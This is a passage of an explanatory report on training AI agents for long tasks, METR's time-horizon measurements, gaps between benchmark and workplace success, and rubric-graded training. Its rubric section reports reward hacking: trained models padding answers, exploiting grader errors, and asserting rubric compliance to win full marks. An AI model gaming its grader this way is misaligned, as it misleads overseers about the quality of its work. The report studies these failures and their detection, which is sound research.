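Kim and colleagues recommend reducing the number of decisions in a task, which stabilised training in their experiments and improved results on long tasks. HiMAC does this by having a planner divide the job into sub-goals, which an executor works on one at a time. Larger actions have a similar effect. For example, an agent can write one script to edit 200 files rather than decide on each edit separately.

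Another method makes long tasks out of short ones. *h1* (2025) used only existing short, simple mathematics problems, chaining them so that each step depended on earlier ones. Training on the chains significantly improved reasoning over longer sequences.

Developers can also raise the limit on steps as the model improves, because an untrained agent that has gone wrong will only add useless steps if the limit is higher. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that handle images as well as text, starts with a low limit on tool calls and raises it to 75 rounds. In a related run with the limit fixed at 75, a model learning from a teacher model got worse on the validation questions as training continued. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the limit automatically based on the agent's rollouts, and the limit settled in the same range whether it started too high or too low.

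The most valuable result would be a model that learned on short tasks and could then do long ones, because developers might never need to train on week-long rollouts. Kim and colleagues found some transfer of this kind, which they call horizon generalisation. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) gives a reason for caution. A small model learned four-step tasks perfectly by imitating correct examples, but then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Accumulated errors do not fully explain this, because even when given a correct history, the model chose the right action only 50.4% of the time beyond the fourth step of the sixteen-step tasks. It did better after training at the full length. This does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because the experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and the longer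 tasks also involved more material to track.

### Splitting long rollouts

A rollout may be too long for the context window in training, as in deployment. Liu and colleagues cut such rollouts into overlapping pieces and put the task and the research paper at the start of each one. They first trained their model to imitate thousands of long rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised its average number of turns per task from 115 to 733. They then applied reinforcement learning in stages with increasing time limits, because a full attempt could take more than 12 hours. Scores on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning papers, rose with each stage.

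| Training completed | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Basic training on agent tasks | 38.63 |
| Imitation of long rollouts, in pieces | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 24 points and reinforcement learning for less than 7. Each stage added training as well as longer limits, so it is unclear from the scores how much the limits contributed. Reinforcement learning added little on other tests. The number of software bugs the model fixed rose from 304 to 314 out of 500, and the number of hard command-line tasks it completed rose from 7 to 8 out of 48.

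KLong shows that reinforcement learning on six-hour rollouts is practical, even for a fairly small group of researchers. But a company that already has the strongest model cannot get most of its improvement by imitating a stronger one.

### Credit for individual steps

A developer can reward milestones, such as reproducing the login bug or finding its cause, so that a rollout receives some reward for partial progress. But somebody has to define the milestones, and an agent may learn to reach them without finishing the task.

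A critic is a model that estimates the likely final reward from the current state, which avoids the need to define rewards for intermediate steps. If its estimate rises from 20% to 60% when the agent finds the cause of a bug, that step earns credit even if a later one ruins the result. GRPO saves computing power by omitting the critic, but several researchers are bringing critics back for long tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) combines a critic with GRPO's comparison of rollouts and applies the method to coding agents in rollouts of up to 300 turns and one hour.

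Critics make mistakes too, and on week-long tasks a critic would have few completed attempts to learn from. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, finds that the field is generally moving from final scores to credit for individual steps. It also concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer.

### Keeping the chips busy

The usual answer to slow rollouts is asynchronous training, in which some chips generate rollouts while others update the model, and neither group waits for the other. In GLM-5's setup, training goes ahead as soon as enough rollouts have finished. Reflection sent each new version of Beam to the chips generating rollouts, and unfinished rollouts continued with the new version, so one rollout could contain tokens from several versions. The tokens Beam learned from were on average five versions old.

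Old data can mislead training, because the current model might no longer take the actions recorded in it. The ratio ρ in the objective partly corrects for this. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a further safeguard that ignores only the tokens that are too old and keeps the rest of a rollout that took a lot of computation to produce. Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous designs on mathematics problems and found that continuous updating reached about the same final performance with much less computing power. It worked best when the training chips could get up to eight updates ahead.

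These methods work for rollouts that last hours, but they look less promising for rollouts that last a week. If the computing power needed rose in proportion to duration, the amount used for 100 million 12-minute rollouts, roughly the size of Beam's run, would be enough for about 120,000 week-long rollouts. In a four-week training run, the first final score would arrive after a week, a quarter of the way through.

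### The dispute over scaling

Even if the remedies work, a larger training run may not be worth its price. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it soon would not be. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later training curve for o3 fitted this pattern, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

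Ord thought developers had accepted such poor returns because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training costs. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which gains would no longer be cheap. Later improvements would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which users pay for on every task.

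In February 2026, Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the evidence was too thin for such a firm conclusion. The charts contain few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was cheap, and methods and training tasks had probably improved a great deal since. Epoch AI agreed that more inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not have solved before with any amount of extra reasoning.

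For its claim about efficiency, Epoch AI pointed to Khatri and colleagues, whose best method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how the score *R* depends on training compute *C*, and fitted this curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The score starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling, *A*. It has made half its possible gain when compute, *C*, reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* = 2, tripling the compute from that point raises the gain to 90% of the possible total, and ten times the compute raises it to 99%, so more compute adds almost nothing after that. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the next 50,000.

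Performance does reach a ceiling as computing power increases, but that ceiling applies only to a particular model, training method and set of data. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and longer answers also raised it. A larger model beat the smaller one's score with a sixth of the training compute. The experiments all involved single answers to mathematics and some coding problems, and Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work.

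Later experiments had mixed results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit its curves. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving at the predicted rate, but the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicted a success rate of 51.7% for a larger model trained with four times as much compute as any run used to make the prediction, and measured 51.3%. Its tasks were also mathematics and code. These results make reinforcement learning easier to plan, but they provide little evidence about rollouts that last for hours.

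### What happened next, and what would settle it

The jump in METR's time-horizon estimates in early 2026 suggests that agents kept improving after Ord's essay. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software engineering test, up from 54.4% for the previous version. These results contradict any prediction that agents would stall in 2026, but they do not test Ord's narrower claim. He expected reinforcement learning to become a costly source of progress, and the results do not separate its contribution from that of better pretraining, better harnesses or longer reasoning.

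Beam is a better test because its developer probably went past the point where Ord expected the returns on reinforcement learning to worsen. Pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens and 23.4 billion active parameters, the internal numbers that the model uses for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. At a plausible 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, pretraining took about 930,000 chip-hours, compared with about 7 million for four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips.

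Reflection reports "no sign of a plateau" as training continued. Beam's score on DeepSWE rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run. At the slope Ord read from the o1 chart, such a small increase in compute would add less than 2 points. But the tests differ, and Reflection added harder software tasks during that stretch, so better data may explain the gain. Beam also matched its earlier performance with fewer tokens and exceeded it with the same number. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making models reason for longer, although the training also let Beam make good use of larger token budgets.

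Skills also transferred between subjects. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run had included any search tasks. Transfer from short tasks to much longer ones would matter more for Ball's forecast, but Beam's results do not measure it.

The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning works on rollouts of several hours. Extending it to week-long rollouts by brute force looks impractical, so progress there probably depends on transfer from shorter tasks, with critics or milestones to help the model learn more from each long attempt. A developer could test this by training copies of one strong model on tasks that last up to an hour, up to six hours and up to a day, with equal computing power and similar difficulty per step, and then testing them all on week-long tasks. If the copy trained on the shortest tasks did nearly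 as well as the others, length would be a much smaller obstacle than it now seems. To settle the argument with Ord, the large AI companies would have to publish what they spend on reinforcement learning and how scores at a fixed number of tokens change as that spending rises.

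## How long a task can agents complete?

Agents now finish much longer tasks than they did two years ago. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded less than half the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Someone who relies on METR's figure will expect AI research to be automated much sooner than someone who relies on OpenAI's.

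### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can grade. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

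Next, METR times people on the same tasks. It recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result. For example, if two people needed 40 and 78 minutes, the length would be √(40 × 78) ≈ 56 minutes. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

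Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Finally, it fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate:

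$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At an 80% success rate, the bracket equals 1/4. In METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, so the model's 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 10 minutes.

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at 12-hour tasks, but it can do many of those tasks nearly every time and many others almost never. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured how often all of a model's attempts at the same task had the same outcome. This happened 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

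### The estimates since March 2025

METR has changed its tasks and its statistics several times, so a comparison between the rows of this table is only approximate.

| Date | Tasks | Highest estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes | 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
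| March 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | – |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

The March 2025 figures come from the first version of Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A later version added OpenAI's o3, whose horizon of about 110 minutes was above the long-run trend.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* then added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to reward-hack. The choice of tasks affected the trend. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks but every 131 days on the new ones, because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

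This set soon became too easy as well. No task in it was longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 completed so many that METR could not measure the model's horizon precisely. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new tasks. These would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour figure applies to public models and to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The models did worse on separate tasks that call for judgement.

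With a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, horizons grow tenfold in a year. This is much faster than the original doubling time of seven months, but it falls between the two rates METR calculated in January, so it is weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026. If this rate continues, models will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had expected models to reach that point between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

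Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she judged that much too low. The new figure of 27 hours, measured on the new tasks, is close to her forecast and well inside the range of 15 to 40 hours to which she had given a 60% chance. METR changed the tasks in between, so this is not a clean test, but the jump to Opus 4.6 may have exaggerated how fast horizons were growing.

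### Horizons at higher success rates

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon for more reliable work. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive material, with the time horizon as the half-life:

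$$p=2^{-t/h},\qquad t_p=h\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

For 80% success, the multiplier is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.322, and 0.322 × 27 hours is 8.7 hours. For 99% success, the multiplier is 0.0145, which gives 23 minutes.

Real agents have more trouble with short tasks than this model predicts. If the chance of failure were constant, the 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter, and for Opus 4.6 it was about ten times shorter.

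Part of the difference comes from the statistics. METR's curve assumes that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

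METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

$$p=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With *k* = 1, this is Ord's model. With *k* below 1, the chance of failing in any given minute is lower on long tasks than on short ones. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve. After a rough correction for errors in the human times, it gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80%, which implies a *k* of about 0.66. The last column of the next table shows what a 27-hour horizon would mean if the model's curve had the same shape.

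| Success rate | Constant chance of failure | Shape of Opus 4.6's corrected curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 3 minutes |

METR considers the correction very uncertain, and the original paper had too few tasks to measure horizons at a 95% success rate with any confidence. The figures in the bottom rows are extrapolations and could be wrong by a large factor. Ord's model is a fair approximation down to the task length that agents complete about 80% of the time, but it is probably too generous for shorter tasks, where agents should rarely fail.

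Ord's model allows for error recovery. For example, an agent that makes a serious mistake every three hours of task time and catches nine out of ten of them will fail about once in 30 hours. If it learns to catch 19 out of 20, it will fail about once in 60 hours, so a modest improvement in recovery doubles the horizon. Better recovery may explain much of the rapid growth in horizons. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 repeatedly tried an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its runs, twice as many as GPT-4, though it was failing at harder tasks.

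Better recovery of this kind lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor, so it cannot explain why agents fail so many short tasks. To explain this, recovery would have to work better on long tasks than on short ones, perhaps because long tasks offer more chances to run tests. A more likely reason is that a given model cannot do some tasks, whatever their length. If a fifth of ten-minute tasks contain something the model cannot do, it cannot complete more than 80% of them, however reliably it does the rest. The high share of unanimous results also supports this explanation. An employer who gives an agent the same kind of job every week might therefore see far higher or far lower reliability than the table suggests.

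### How much the numbers depend on the analysis

Every tenfold increase in task length is an equal step on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, without assuming that it rises steadily. Difficulty rose fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look the same on the chart.

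This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with METR's, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for extrapolation, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from days to weeks without much improvement in the models. If it rises more steeply, horizons could grow more slowly even while the models improve as fast as before. Human time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty outside software. When METR tried the method on tasks that involve understanding video, human time poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

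METR treats the human completion times as exact, although people differ widely in speed. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if the times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. The November figure could then be anywhere from roughly 12 to 62 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the human times by the same number raises or lowers every model's horizon together, so it doesn't change the slope of the trend.

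Some of the corrections would raise the horizons. On the longer tasks in the original set, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR uses only the times from successful attempts. People who would have needed the longest are more likely to have given up, so the tasks look shorter than they are. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, long tasks would look too short, and recent models would be improving faster than the chart shows.

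METR's own checks mostly lowered the estimates. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Counting only the tasks METR has kept private reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, because the model had done exceptionally well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of those problems. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these analysis decisions.

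Such errors matter less than they seem to when predicting the date of a milestone. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by just over four months, and one that is off by a factor of ten shifts it by a year. The errors matter more to someone deciding which tasks to give an agent today.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both.

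Data from inside AI companies provide a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two ranges of task length.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
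| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs models for users. These figures are not adjusted for task length, so the gap may exist because monitoring jobs are shorter.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The table understates progress if researchers handed over harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

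In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026), its report that month, describes an intern that handles tasks of a few days under human direction. The November figures include only work that agents finished without help, so they don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's announcement.

Drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month gives a rough time horizon for this work. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. METR's figure of 27 hours is 12 times the October horizon. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. A curve drawn through two points is weak evidence, especially for the 80% figures, which are far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, agents seem to have become much better at tasks of several hours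 without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest claim about this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons at 80% success. He estimates benchmark horizons by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, into METR horizons. For real work, he uses OpenAI's data and comparable figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4. His benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the real-work horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

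Naam also compares the time horizons at both companies with that of September's most advanced models, which the conversion puts at 26.7 hours for 80% success. His ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google imply that agents there reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The 26.7 hours looks much too high. In November, METR measured a horizon of about 27 hours at 50% success, which corresponds to between 5 and 9 hours at 80%. On that basis, the horizon in METR's tests is roughly 24 to 43 times the one in OpenAI's work. Naam's ratio of 33 is therefore plausible, but his ratio of 133 is probably due more to the conversion than to how the agents perform.

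Naam lists three objections from his critics, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This objection weakens the larger ratios, but the smaller ones still hold with METR's own data.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little Anthropic data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold lead would put Anthropic a year and a half ahead, which is hard to believe. An Anthropic lead would also not explain the 33- and 41-fold gaps, because those compare the same models on benchmarks and at work.

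The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, because a file is missing or the idea does not work. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests, whereas a company's records include them. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Under Ord's model, this would shorten the 80% horizon by nearly three quarters but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. If 20% were impossible, no agent could succeed at more than 80% of tasks, however short they were. Impossible tasks could therefore explain why the gap is so much wider at 80% than at 50%, and why the 80% horizon has hardly moved.

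### Closing the gap

The remaining 12-fold difference at 50% may come largely from how well the people used for comparison know the work. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues used a small set of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take someone who already knows the code 1.5 to 5.4 hours. OpenAI's 2 hours 15 minutes falls inside that range, which could explain the difference if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who is familiar with the work.

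Standards for success also differ. METR asked software maintainers to review recent agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of these solutions. Agents can often fix such faults once a person points them out, but OpenAI's figures count only work done without human help. Epoch AI applied a similarly demanding standard to its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the level it expects of its employees.

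An AI company could test these explanations on a few hundred of its own tasks, drawn at random from everything its researchers need done, including work they would not normally give to an agent. The company would time both researchers who know the project and skilled newcomers on a sample of the tasks, which would also reveal any that are impossible. Reviewers would decide whether the work was good enough to use without knowing whether a person or an agent had done it. The company would then run the same models on this set and on METR's tasks, and repeat the comparison with each new model so that changes in what researchers delegate could not affect the trend.

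If the newcomers' times and the removal of impossible tasks closed most of the gap, METR's horizons would be sound, and an employer could divide them by a known factor to estimate horizons at work. If a large gap remained, Kapoor and colleagues would have good evidence that success on checkable tasks carries over poorly to ordinary work. Whether the gap is growing matters even more than its size. At the current pace, a constant 12-fold gap means that horizons at work trail METR's by about 13 months. If horizons at work keep doubling every five months while METR's double every 3.6, the gap will nearly double each year, and forecasts based on METR's chart will become less accurate.

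## Do agents improve at work that has no automatic check?

On most open-ended tasks that researchers have tried, agents do worse than a competent professional but better than agents did a year ago. The main exception is forecasting, where the best agents now match professionals. Ball expects model graders to bring similar progress to fields such as law, while Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between checkable and open-ended work.

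### Two routes from checkable work to open-ended work

Agents could improve at work that has no automatic check in two ways. First, the habits an agent learns while fixing software, such as planning, testing its work and abandoning dead ends, may transfer to tasks like researching a corporate takeover. Second, developers can use a substitute for the automatic check, such as a rubric, a model that predicts which answer people would prefer, or an outcome that arrives months later.

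Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* argues that OpenAI's Deep Research came about largely through transfer. OpenAI said it had trained the agent with the same methods as o1, on tasks that needed a browser and programming tools. The essay guesses from a launch announcement that training made the model more reliable at the separate parts of a long job, and that prompting and longer runs put the parts together. Beam improved at web search before its training included any search tasks, which also fits the idea of transfer, but finding a fact on the web is fairly easy to check.

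*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested transfer more directly, using small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It kept the training recipe the same but varied the prompts, which ranged from mathematics to open-ended chat, and the source of the reward. The reward came either from an automatic verifier or from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers to score new ones.

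Transfer worked much better from chat to mathematics and coding than in the reverse direction. Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. Training with a verifier improved open-ended work only up to a point, whatever the prompts were. Further gains required a reward model, and they were larger when the prompts were more open-ended. These results suggest that developers cannot rely on transfer alone, and that Ball was right to make so much of his forecast depend on graders. However, the models in these experiments gave single answers without extended reasoning, so habits such as planning and testing had little chance to carry over.

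### A legal memo on a rubric

Suppose a client wants to leave a supply contract two years early, and a law firm has an agent write a memo on whether it can. A model grader decides whether the memo meets each criterion *k* on a rubric, giving $c_k$ = 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the memo earns:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The table scores two invented memos.

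| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers whether the client can leave | 25 | Met | Met |
| Quotes the termination clause | 20 | Met | Met |
| Supports each legal claim with a case | 20 | Not met | Met |
| Addresses counterarguments | 15 | Not met | Met |
| States what remains uncertain | 10 | Met | Met |
| Has a clear structure | 10 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | **100** | **55** | **100** |

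Memo A is two pages long. It cites no case for one of its claims and does not address the supplier's likely reply. Memo B is nine pages long and does not give its answer until page six. It cites a real case that does not support the claim, and the grader missed this. Its counterarguments could apply to almost any contract dispute, and it gets the marks for structure because it has headings and bullet points. Neither memo mentions that the client must give notice by Friday, and the rubric does not cover deadlines.

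A partner at the firm would probably rather start from Memo A, since adding a missing case is quicker than discovering that one of a dozen is wrong. But training would favour Memo B. If two of eight attempts resemble Memo B and six resemble Memo A, GRPO gives them the same advantages as the two fixes and six failures in the login-bug example, so it pushes the model towards padding as strongly as towards a working fix.

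### What happens when models train on rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports problems similar to both of Memo B's weaknesses, the citation that fooled the grader and the padding that the rubric rewarded. The grader used in training gave credit for criteria that stronger models judged unmet. Strong models also compared answers from before and after training, rating them on five aspects of quality. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they didn't have the rubric. The rubric had rewarded complete and explicit coverage more than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance.

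A better grader would therefore catch the bad citation but might still prefer the padded memo. Both verdicts came from models, so the study does not show which answers people would have preferred. Still, weak judging does not easily explain the reversal.

Models can also learn to persuade the grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the task required. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups. Because the scores in these groups are identical, the rubric gives GRPO no further training signal from them, even though some of the answers are still bad.

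Several remedies would help with the legal memo:

- *OPD Before RL* regrades suspicious answers with a model that must quote supporting text for each criterion and give no credit for claims of compliance alone.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check whatever they can, and shows the model grader only the material it needs for each criterion. For the memo, a program could confirm that every case exists, and the grader would see one claim and one case and decide whether the case supports the claim.
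- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. Its example of the problem is a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. If that criterion is sometimes missing, the trick pays less reliably.

Developers also need to know when reward hacking has begun. *Rubric Dropout* compares the training reward with a separate measure of quality that training cannot affect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the grader so researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them and whether a detector catches the exploitation.

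None of this would have kept the client from missing Friday's deadline, because someone who knows the deadline matters has to put it in the rubric. In open-ended work, much of the skill is noticing requirements that nobody thought to list.

Rubrics can also guide an agent while it works. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, includes 19 professional tasks in finance, education, healthcare and law. Each would take an experienced person about three days. Agents worked for 12 hours, submitting drafts to a separate grader with private criteria and using its feedback to revise them. Their average score across the tasks rose with time along an S-shaped curve, like the kind Khatri and colleagues fitted to training compute. Scores in software and formal mathematics followed the same kind of curve.

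Agents can evidently use criticism of open-ended work. But even if their improvement curves have the same shape in law and software, they may not improve as fast or reach as high a level in law. Each score is that of the best draft so far, so it can never fall, and many of these tasks use the same criteria for feedback and scoring. A lawyer reading the first and last drafts without the rubric might see a smaller improvement.

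### Forecasting, where the answer comes late

Forecasters weigh incomplete evidence about elections, wars and markets, and nobody can check their reasoning when they make a forecast. A few months later, a program can score the forecast against what happened. Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on questions that have already been settled, provided it has not seen the answers.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Its scores are logarithmic, so a lead of 20 points per question means roughly that one side gave the actual outcome a probability of 61% where the other gave it 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores relative to the professionals'.

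| Season | Bots' score per question, relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Bots have done better still in other contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

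Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer comparison. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depends on picking the good ones. A bot's score also depends on more than its language model, because its builder decides how it searches for news and combines several forecasts.

The gap in the table seemed to widen for most of a year, then almost disappeared. A forecast that extended the trend in mid-2025 would have been badly wrong. Early trends could also mislead in other open-ended work, where there are fewer results and the scoring is less exact.

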